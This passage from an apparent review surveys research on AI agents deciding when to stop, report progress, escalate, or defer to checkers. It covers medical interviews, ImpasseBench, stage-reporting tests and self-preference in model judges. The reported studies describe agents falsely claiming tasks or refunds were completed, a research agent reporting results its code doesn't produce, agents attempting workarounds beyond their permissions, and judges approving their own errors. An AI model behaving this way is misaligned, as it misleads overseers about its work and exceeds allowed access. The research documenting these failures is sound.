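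Under the enforced rule, the software counted the judgements itself and, after the fifth, removed every option except answering. This design guarantees a positive Δ, so the gain in success is more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but part of that gain came from making the agent answer at all. With random judgements at a matching rate, the rule still produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B.

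The limit of five also suits this test, in which failed sources recovered after at most three bad results. When the researchers added sources that recovered after five, the rule stopped just too soon and lowered success on those questions by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

### Stronger models and a second tool

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its stopping partly on the evidence. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgements, so they compared sources that failed from the start with sources that failed from the third result. At the same step, the model answered 12 percentage points more often when the source had been failing for longer (interval 5 to 18). But on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule stepped in, the model had used its whole budget when run without the rule. The rule raised its success on a permanently failing source from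 40% to 51%. The test covered only 100 questions, and the average gain of 2.2 points across all six patterns could be chance.

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, compared with 11% with the mode off. But it also stopped when more queries would have helped. On 47% of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures, it answered before getting any real result.

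A further experiment was closer to a choice between branches, because instead of giving up, agents could switch from the failed tool to a slower backup search that worked. With this clear alternative, some models left the bad branch promptly. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically switched after the first useless result. But Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action, and its success fell to 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

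The main pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. When the failed results were on topic but lacked the answer, agents judged them less accurately and answered somewhat more often. They answered 5% to 21% of these questions after judging five results useless. These failures were simulated, and a real tool may return partial or outdated information that is harder to classify. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a similar gap between evidence and action in coding agents that hit a barrier.

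### Moving through a fixed list of questions

Useless questions are a bigger problem with a patient than with a search tool, because a patient's time and patience are limited. Many health services therefore use decision trees, in which each reply determines the next question. *Arbor* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models follow such a tree. All five authors work for Sword Health, which sells digital health care and developed Arbor, so they have a commercial interest in good results.

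The tree for assessing patients had 449 positions and 980 links between them. In the comparison system, the model received the whole tree, about 120,000 tokens, and had to keep track of its own position. In Arbor, the software stores the position and shows the model only the links leading out of it, about two on average. The model picks a link, or stays where it is if the patient's reply doesn't settle the question. If it moves, it immediately checks whether earlier replies settle the next question too. A separate call then writes the message to the patient.

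The test ran each system five times on each of 174 decision points from 20 real conversations. Average accuracy across ten models was 58.8% with the whole tree and 88.2% with Arbor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 43.3% to 91.1%, while the small Qwen3 30B improved from 14.9% but reached only 66.7%. Conversations averaged about nine decisions, so if errors were independent, a system with 88.2% accuracy would complete only about a third of conversations without a mistake.

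These figures measure moves through a fixed tree, whose designers had already chosen the questions and the endpoints. The closest the model can come to asking for more evidence is to stay where it is in the tree. Silva and colleagues accepted only one correct move per turn, so they counted even a reasonable request for clarification as an error wherever their reference path moved on. The test therefore can't show whether another question would have helped.

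### Deciding when an open interview should end

Without a tree, the model has to make that decision itself. *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (Reis, Henriques and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits the decision between the model and the software. After each reply, the model prunes that line of questioning as fully answered or expands it with follow-up questions, each with a priority from "low" to "urgent". The software ends the interview once the patient has covered a set share of ten topics, such as medications and family history, or when the interview reaches a cap.

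The system can count a topic as covered before it has learned enough. For example, one detailed reply about family history counts as full coverage, even if a follow-up question would change the diagnosis. Five physicians gave the system high ratings for ease of use, but Reis and colleagues didn't test whether it pruned the right questions or stopped at the right time.

More recent tests do measure stopping. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated patients who each had one to four conditions. The model could ask up to 20 questions and ended the interview by naming its diagnoses. GPT-5.6 stopped after a median of seven questions and named exactly the right set of conditions in only 8% of cases.

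To test whether stopping early was the cause, the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions. After every turn, a separate call listed the diagnoses that the conversation so far supported. The overlap between these lists and the true conditions didn't improve after the point where the model would have stopped, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. After 20 questions, the lists contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four.

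Part of the problem was GPT-5.6's choice of questions. On a set of respiratory cases, a simple program that always picked the most informative question gained more information per question than GPT-5.6 did. GPT-5.6 also tended to pursue whatever the patient mentioned first. In patients with two equally severe conditions, it found the one behind the opening complaint 65% of the time and the other 32% of the time. Better questions would solve only part of the problem, because GPT-5.6 named the exact set of conditions in only 11% of cases even when it received the patient's whole record at the start.

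The other models' stopping points depended on how the prompt displayed the budget. Four open models stopped after a median of 17 to 20 questions when a counter after each reply showed how many they had used. In earlier runs, which put the counter in the system's instructions instead, they stopped after 8 to 14. The runs were done at different times, so the counter may not explain the whole difference. Still, the open models' behaviour resembles that of Zhang and colleagues' agents, which waited for a stated deadline. Such tests often set a cap. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lets the model end an interview when it judges the evidence sufficient, but forces a diagnosis after 10 turns.

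### When the missing facts are known

It is hard to say when a medical interview has gathered enough evidence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, avoided this problem by using puzzles in which a program can check whether the facts obtained so far leave only one possible answer. In one example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking about gills, eggs and feathers is enough to tell all four apart, so the puzzle has three missing facts, but a player who learns that the animal has gills already knows it is a shark and can stop.

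In the logic puzzles, models almost always recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They often answered before they had enough facts to determine the answer. Models that asked more questions tended to gather sufficient facts more often, and this link was stronger when more facts were missing. Most models that found a relevant fact only on their second question did nearly as well as when they found one on their first.

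So continuing seems to help in these puzzles but not in the CLIMB interviews. This is probably because a relevant question in a logic puzzle always yields a definite fact, whereas GPT-5.6's later medical questions kept returning to its first idea. The value of continuing depends on the question the model would ask next, not on the best question available.

Huang and colleagues also show why correct answers are a poor measure of a model's questioning. On an older medical test, one model answered roughly 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the opening information alone, so a model can score fairly well there without asking anything. In the puzzles, the hidden answer varies while the opening information stays the same, so always guessing the most likely answer doesn't work.

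Asking a model whether it has enough information gives mixed results. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) tested this with models reading long documents piece by piece. Across five models, a rule based on the model's verbal answer stopped the reading before the needed passage on 8.4% to 45.6% of questions, and answers given that early were wrong. The study's own stopping method stopped too soon on at most 12% of questions, so stopping early can work even when a model's verbal answer is unreliable.

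### Stopping too early and too late

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence is in. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five leading models for it. When the correct option was removed from multiple-choice medical questions, the models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time on one set and 53% to 82% on another. The multiple-choice format encourages models to pick an option, so these rates probably overstate the problem in conversation. On 861 open-ended health questions, the models gave an inappropriate answer 30% of the time on average, when they should have asked for details, declined or referred the person elsewhere. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

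Diagnoses tend to be worse when models stop asking questions early. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), every model scored higher on diagnosis in consultations where it had gathered enough information. Those consultations may also have involved easier patients, so the difference doesn't show how much further questioning would have helped. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models that asked more questions generally took better histories in non-emergency cases, and it suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower partly because it asked too few. But some models asked several questions and still took poor histories.

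Long interviews bring diminishing returns. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that accuracy barely improved beyond a short interview and that extra turns mostly added low-yield questions. In the study of automated queries to clinicians described earlier, the first question also added far more than the fourth or fifth. Some late questions simply repeat earlier ones. *TeleMedBench* (2026) counts a question as redundant if the patient has already answered it clearly and nothing has happened since that could change the answer. This definition misses useless questions that haven't been asked before, which can waste just as much of the interview.

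To compare models fairly, a test has to record both stopping too early and asking too many questions. Otherwise, a model could score well simply by asking more or fewer questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) measures both errors for clarifying questions, which a model asks when a request is vague. It records how often the model resolves every necessary point before it answers, and how often it asks another question after resolving them all.

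Even useful clarifying questions can make people less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant had asked them clarifying questions spent less time checking its response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. The clinic manager might likewise trust a diagnosis more because the model had asked sensible questions about the schedule, even if it then misread the replies.

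In medicine, a missed illness usually matters far more than a minute of the patient's time, which seems to favour asking more. But a question can also turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Let a be the chance that the next question corrects a wrong diagnosis and b the chance that it spoils a correct one. The question is then worth

M × (a − b) − c.

If a wrong diagnosis is 1,000 times as bad as one extra question, asking is worthwhile as soon as a exceeds b by more than 0.1 percentage points. But if b is larger than a, asking does more harm the worse a wrong diagnosis is. b may have been larger in the CLIMB interviews with patients who had a single condition. The four open models gave exactly the right diagnosis in 25% of these cases after three questions and in 15% at the limit of 20. That measure counts any extra diagnosis as a failure, but a doctor might accept a longer list if it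 were more likely to include a dangerous illness. For that doctor, the extra questions would do less harm than the drop suggests.

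## Does it recognise that a task is finished, or cannot be finished?

The clinic model should stop once it has confirmed the double bookings in the schedule, or if the schedule is locked and only the manager can open it. If it keeps trying to open the locked schedule, it can use up its whole budget while the manager, who could unlock the file in a minute, never hears about the problem.

Agents that meet an obstacle nearly always see enough evidence to recognise it, but many carry on anyway. Their reports of their progress are also unreliable, and different models make errors at different stages of a task.

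### Reporting the stage of a task

Many agent frameworks let a signal from the model end the run. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues tested whether such signals are accurate. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and added one instruction: every message to the customer had to end with a tag naming the stage of the task. The tags had these meanings:

- Needs information: the agent is still finding out what the problem is.
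- Ready: the agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
- In progress: the agent has changed something, but the task isn't done.
- Completed: nothing remains to be done.

The researchers worked out the correct tag from the replayed state of the simulated system. On the telecom tasks, four of the eleven models they ran in full almost never wrote a tag. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, gave the correct tag.

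| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 misreported their stage mid-task, they usually named one that the task had already left. Anyone watching their tags would think that the agent hadn't started, when it had already changed something. In 67% of its runs with at least two mid-task reports, each model got every one of those reports wrong.

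GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. It tracked the middle of the task perfectly but often failed to report that the task was over. Claude Opus 5 showed a milder form of this and was correct 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% after completion.

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depend on how the software reads their replies. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, and the original parser rejected all of its tags. The model therefore scored zero at every stage until the researchers removed the wrapper. GPT-6 Astra tracked the task best, but a framework with an equally strict parser would have received no valid report from it.

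GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion may also be less serious than its 48.1% accuracy suggests. It never wrote "completed" at the 18 checkpoints that followed a correct handover to a human, or at 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed the problem was solved. It was right at 65 of the remaining 75 checkpoints. In these telecom tasks, the customer controls part of the system, so waiting for confirmation can be sensible even if the goal has been met. However, Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords, and their data can't show that the model was waiting out of caution.

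### Missing reports and wrong reports

A framework that receives no usable report has a different problem from one that receives a false report. To separate them, Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a test with 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one task, the user asks the model to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has moved, when the model should report that work remains. It can fail in four ways:

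- It calls the notification tool instead of reporting.
- It replies in words but leaves out the report.
- It writes the report in an invalid format.
- It names the wrong stage.

Six of the seven models in the main test reported much more reliably after the task was done than before. The difference was largest for Qwen3.5-35B, which was right 97.9% of the time at completion, but only 1.2% when it was ready to act and 2.9% after the first step.

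Most of these failures were missing or badly formatted reports, not wrong ones. In a later batch with the same models, only 11.4% of replies were fully correct at the two checkpoints where the model could act or had just acted. The model called a tool instead of reporting in 48.1% of replies, left out the report in 25.4%, and used an invalid format in 10.7%. But on τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 almost always wrote a valid tag that named the wrong stage. Claude Opus 5 was correct 98.8% of the time at completion in StageIF, far more often than on τ²-bench, so which stage a model is weak at can depend on the test.

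Failure to recognise the current stage explains little of the StageIF result. Stating the true stage in the prompt narrowed the gap between completion and earlier stages by at most about a sixth in the six models with a clear gap. A reminder at the end of the prompt cut omitted reports from 25.4% to 16.6%, but it had little effect on how often the models called a tool instead of reporting.

Asking a model directly can recover a missing report of the task's stage. When three models had given a useful reply without a tag, a separate question about the stage got the right answer about 98% of the time. However, the right answer was always "needs information", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. Asking did not correct false reports of completion. Six models that had made such a report mid-task answered "completed" again all 820 times they were asked about the stage.

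### What makes a model say "completed" too soon

Wang and colleagues also produced false completion reports by changing the model's options. When one step was done and another remained, such as notifying the participants, they removed the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, but the share of replies that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models.

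Part of the rise came from models reporting more often, in 75.8% of replies after the change compared with 30.7% before it. The share of reports that falsely claimed completion also rose, from about 20% to 85%.

This experiment can't show which change was responsible, because the researchers made both at once. Removing the tool leaves the model with nothing left to do, while the note may lead it to take "completed" to mean that its own part is over, which would be true. A follow-up with eight models varied the two changes separately, along with the wording of the tool's feedback. Withdrawing the tool increased false completion reports in every model, and assigning the step to another system generally did too. Neither experiment shows what the models believed about the user's task.

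The ambiguity matters when several agents share a job. If the agent that moved the meeting reports "completed" and the software closes the job, nobody may notice that the participants were never told about the change.

### False claims at the end of a run

In StageIF, the script decides when the model has to report, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined what agents claimed when they ended runs themselves. In its main data, eight models made 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, or about 6% of all runs, the agent's last message said it had completed an action, such as a refund. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

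False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. Advani suggests that the telecom customer's ability to check the system may discourage false claims. This is a reasonable guess, but telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and it had just 15 false claims.

Advani found the claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". The labels matched human judgement on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. But the method may wrongly count an agent that made a real but incorrect change and described it truthfully.

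A second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks with simulated apps. Agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so their language doesn't need interpreting. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". That rate doesn't cover all failures, because Advani excluded runs with no entry and agent designs that always wrote "success". It also doesn't cover current models, because the runs used older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

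Agents can make false claims about the content of their work as well as about whether it is finished. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* that a research agent may report a result that its own code doesn't produce.

Agents can also finish a task without saying so. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that control a body in a simulated world and must report when they reach the goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed four reports. A benchmark that checked only the state of the world would count these unreported episodes as successes.

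### Two ways of ending a run

To test whether reporting affects the work itself, Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the scheduling and support tasks under two arrangements, with 576 runs of each. In the first, every text reply needed a stage tag, and the software stopped the run if the tag was "completed" or missing. In the second, the model received no reporting instructions. The software checked only whether each reply called a tool, and passed control to the simulated user if it didn't.

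The models completed 40.8% of tasks with the tags and 53.8% without them, a difference of 13 percentage points (interval 7.1 to 19.4). With the tags, the strict response to a missing tag ended 22.7% of runs before the work was finished, while false reports of completion ended only 1.6%.

The stopping rule may not account for all 13 points, because the reporting instructions may also have changed how the models worked. Individual models also differed widely from the average. Seven did better without the tags, by 4 to 68 points, and one did worse by 25. A developer would need to test their chosen model with their chosen stopping rule.

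### Twelve obstacles

A task can also be impossible to finish without help. *Knowing When to Stop*, published in October 2026, introduces ImpasseBench, which adds one of twelve obstacles to software repairs that an agent could normally complete.

| Type of obstacle | Number | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The agent can't write to the source files | Try permitted fixes, then ask for outside help |
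| Blocked testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and say that it is unverified |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The connection fails twice, then recovers | Try again and continue |
| Bug already absent | 1 | The code already works | Check, then report that there is nothing to fix |

Eight models attempted 102 repairs, with up to 80 steps per attempt. They worked with and without a special tool for requesting help, and also without any obstacle for comparison, for a total of 19,371 runs. The mix of obstacles matters because an agent that gives up at the first error would fail on the temporary faults, and one that never asks for help would waste steps on the persistent barriers.

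For most obstacles, the researchers defined the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. If the system refuses an edit, the agent has seen enough once it also sees that the file belongs to the system administrator, or once the system refuses its attempt to change the file's permissions. The refused edit alone isn't enough, because the agent might be able to correct the permissions. For a lasting loss of connection, the agent must see three failed calls in a row, since the test's temporary fault clears after two. These thresholds suit the test, but a real connection might recover after the fourth failure.

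Without the special tool, agents that faced persistent barriers gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, typically within about eight steps. Yet 33.5% of the runs continued until they used up the budget. On average, agents made about 39 more tool calls after they had enough evidence. The standard finishing tool would have let them stop honestly at any point by marking the work as unverified and explaining why.

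Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted its budget in 90.4% of these runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Coding ability doesn't explain the difference. The two Qwen3-Coder models were the weakest at unobstructed repairs, but they exhausted their budget in only 0.6% of runs because they usually submitted their work as unverified.

Agents did particularly badly when the bug was already absent. They reported that there was nothing to fix and left the code unchanged in only 10.7% of those runs. Before changing anything, many had successfully run a relevant check, so they had evidence that the job was already done.

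### A way to ask for help

In the other half of the runs, the researchers gave the agents an escalation tool, which ends the run and sends a ticket describing the problem and the help needed. They also instructed the agents to use it for persistent problems they couldn't solve, so the results show the combined effect of the tool and the instruction.

In pairs of runs where the agent had enough evidence both with and without the tool, budget exhaustion fell from 34.0% to 6.7% and the average number of later tool calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The table shows how the effect varied across all the persistent-barrier runs.

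| Model | Budget exhausted without the tool | Budget exhausted with the tool | Runs that ended in a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
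| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

Some agents also tried workarounds that their permissions or instructions didn't allow, always after they had sufficient evidence. The tool cut the share of runs with such attempts from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The tool also led to some premature handoffs. When the connection failed twice and then recovered, agents asked for help in 10 of 816 runs without having written any repair. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, although it was among the best models at stopping when a barrier persisted. All nine requests followed a failure in the file editor. Terra and Kimi K2.5 carried on after the same failure in 14 other runs, and eight of their repairs passed the tests.

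Ten unnecessary requests matter little in this experiment, which has far more persistent barriers than temporary faults. In everyday work, temporary faults may be much more common than persistent ones, so even a low rate of premature handoffs could leave people with many unnecessary requests.

GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74.1% of the persistent-barrier tickets as sufficient for someone to take over the task. Nearly all the tickets named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with human ones, and the judge gave the highest marks to tickets written by GPT-5.6 Terra itself, although it couldn't see which model had written each ticket.

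### Reminding a model of its own evidence

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, so the researchers added a monitor to the software around it. The monitor uses fixed rules to detect patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. When it finds one, it sends the model a list of the evidence and a partly completed ticket. It also prompts the model to consider what work remains possible, but the model still decides what to do.

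In a test on 102 new repair tasks, each with five persistent barriers, the model requested help in 42.5% of runs with the monitor and 16.3% without it. After each accepted request, a script removed the barrier and let the model continue with its remaining steps. The share of bugs the model eventually fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Of the 72 additional repairs, 63 came when the agent couldn't read or write to the source files, two obstacles that produce clear error patterns. The monitor gave no reminders for a lost connection, because repeated failures alone don't show whether a connection will recover.

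On unobstructed tasks, the model solved 49.0% with the monitor and 50.3% without it. The monitor gave no reminders in any of these runs, so the difference is probably due to chance, but the sample was too small to meet the researchers' standard for ruling out harm. They tested only one model, and its improvement depended on help arriving immediately, whereas a clinic manager, for example, might not answer a ticket until the next morning.

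### Knowing a state and acting on it

StageIF and ImpasseBench both show that a model's behaviour can change while the state of the task stays the same. In StageIF, models reported that they had finished when a tool was taken away and the remaining step was reassigned. In ImpasseBench, agents stopped sooner when given an extra tool and an instruction, although they still took an average of 7.5 steps to gather sufficient evidence. Whether a model stops or says it has finished therefore depends on its options as well as the evidence it has.

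This makes it hard to tell from a model's behaviour what it has recognised. An agent that keeps trying to edit a locked file may not have understood the error, or may have understood it and continued anyway. ImpasseBench doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because its rules check only which errors appeared in the run. In the experiments on failed searches, agents were asked for their judgements, and many kept searching after calling the results useless.

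*Agentic Self-Awareness* tested, in the same runs, whether GPT-5.5 recognised that it couldn't properly complete a task and whether it then responded correctly. One task, for example, asked it to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Across 64 command-line tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%). Its response was fully correct in only 26 (40.6%), where it formally abandoned the task for the right reason and didn't invent a result. Some of the gap may come from the strict requirements for abandoning a task, so failing to meet them doesn't always mean that the agent ignored the obstacle.

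The agent had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only after work had begun. Even with improved instructions and control software, it properly abandoned 44% of command-line tasks with such obstacles, compared with 65% to 97% of those where the problem was visible earlier. One example of such an obstacle would be a locked schedule that the clinic model discovers halfway through its investigation.

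Asking the agent to reconsider sometimes helped. In a set of retail tasks, after one neutral challenge, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and abandoned 2.5% of its right ones. This result was much better than the 820 repeated errors in the study of progress reports, perhaps partly because the retail agent could gather more evidence before answering again.

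Optimising an agent only for giving up on impossible tasks can make it worse at possible ones. The researchers used an automated search to find instructions and control software that scored well on impossible tasks. For command-line work, this raised the share of correct responses from 45.3% to 93.8%, but this was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. They then repeated the search for retail work and tested the result on new tasks. The agent handled 8 of 32 impossible tasks correctly, no more than before, and completed 9 of 32 possible tasks, down from 19. A version selected for both giving up correctly and completing possible tasks still completed 19.

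## Is it better to give the decision to another model or to a fixed check?

Suppose the clinic model concludes that waits rose because a nurse left, and the manager wants to check this before hiring a replacement. The manager could ask the same model to review its conclusion, ask a different model, or write code that checks whether the nurse left before waits began to rise. The code would reject the conclusion, because waits began to rise in May and the nurse left in June. But the manager would have to know beforehand that those two dates mattered.

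In the tests so far, a fixed check that reads the right records has made fewer mistakes than a model that reads only the text of the run. A second model can help when nobody can write such a check, mainly if it is capable and makes different mistakes from the first model.

### Do models favour their own work?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models reconsider their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, such as a test result. The models struggled to correct themselves, and some of their scores fell. A possible reason comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that models tended to prefer their own news summaries to those of other models. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

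A model that prefers its own work when judging isn't always biased, because the work may be better. Even when it is worse, the judge may just be guessing. It probably finds the questions it got wrong hard, so it may also struggle to tell the right answer from its own wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from guessing by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge rates both equally highly against the correct answer, it is unsure rather than favouring itself.

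On a reading test, for example, a Llama 4 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reruns of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. Once this was accounted for, only about half of the results still showed a statistically significant bias. On one set of everyday requests, the difference between the probabilities a model gave its own and other models' wrong answers was close to zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and rose to 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion.

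In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used answers of similar quality. Two other models scored the answers of 20 models to 100 requests, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with similarly scored ones, seeing each pair in both orders. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often each model consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

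Eight models favoured their own answers when judging, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, whichever order the answers were shown in, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% when the strongly biased judges compared the answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and chose the one that won on most of them.

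The evidence against self-review is stronger when it comes to accepting wrong results, which harms a workflow far more than favoring one of two equally good branches. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, which left no room for differences of taste. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the answer themselves. Using a panel of several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

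### Making the same mistake twice

A model may also approve its own error because it makes the same error again when it checks. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. In a fresh session, each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them.

All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was the judge's own. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

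When the models answered the question again without seeing the earlier answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Hiding the answer therefore isn't enough if the model misreads the image in the same way each time. After five rounds in which each model used its own verdict as feedback, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted. At most 6% were corrected.

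These results seem to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most self-preference is uncertainty. This may be because their judges always saw a better answer alongside the wrong one, which could have exposed some mistakes, while Jin and colleagues' judges saw one answer at a time. Jin and colleagues' models were also small and had to interpret images, so a stronger model checking text may well repeat fewer of its own errors.

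Asking a narrower question worked better than asking for a general review. The model answered the question again and, if the two answers differed, identified the smallest visible detail that would decide between them. A fresh session then reported that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule determined whether the report supported the original answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also withdrew approval from 12% of the correct ones.

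Similarly, the clinic manager could ask the model, "In which month did waits begin to rise?" The answer could disprove the model's argument that the nurse's departure caused the longer waits, whereas asking directly whether the departure caused them makes it easy for the model to repeat that argument.

### Does a different model do better?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the improvement from producing new answers until the checker accepts one:

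gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 16 wrong, so 77% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the checker accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 6 points.

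Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

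Some of the advantage of checking answers from other model families may come from the mix of models, since a strong model often ends up checking weaker ones, whose answers leave more room for improvement. However, the gain also shrank as the two models' answers became more similar, which supports the idea that shared mistakes matter.

Buvanesh and colleagues ran a small experiment in which Qwen3.5-4B wrote the solutions and either it or one of four other models ranked them. On competition mathematics, replacing Qwen3.5-4B with the larger GPT-OSS-20B as judge cut the ranking error from 0.17 to 0.07 and raised the accuracy of the chosen solution from 67.6% to 75.0%. On coding, the same change cut the ranking error from 0.23 to 0.13 and raised accuracy from 57.0% to 71.6%.

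But Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family, also improved the results. So a judge can help by being more capable, even if it comes from the same developer.

Gemma-4-E4B, a model from another family, had almost the same amount of bias on the coding problems as Qwen3.5-4B had when judging itself, but the two erred on partly different pairs of solutions. In 7.7% of all pairs, Gemma ranked the solutions correctly and Qwen didn't, while in 6.2% only Qwen was correct. Even a perfect method of choosing between their verdicts would fix only about a third of Qwen's ranking errors, because both models were wrong on the rest.

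In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed the work. The main score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that match a planted error.

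The same model scored only slightly higher in a fresh session (28.6%) than in the original conversation (27.1%). GPT-5.4 did not score significantly higher than the fresh session, in the statistical sense, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than same-model review.

The benefit came from combining reviewers. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

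The records behind the same-model figures are weak. Song discarded one batch of reviews after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining same-model records contain no raw output, so nobody can confirm that they are unedited.

### When the answer isn't in the text

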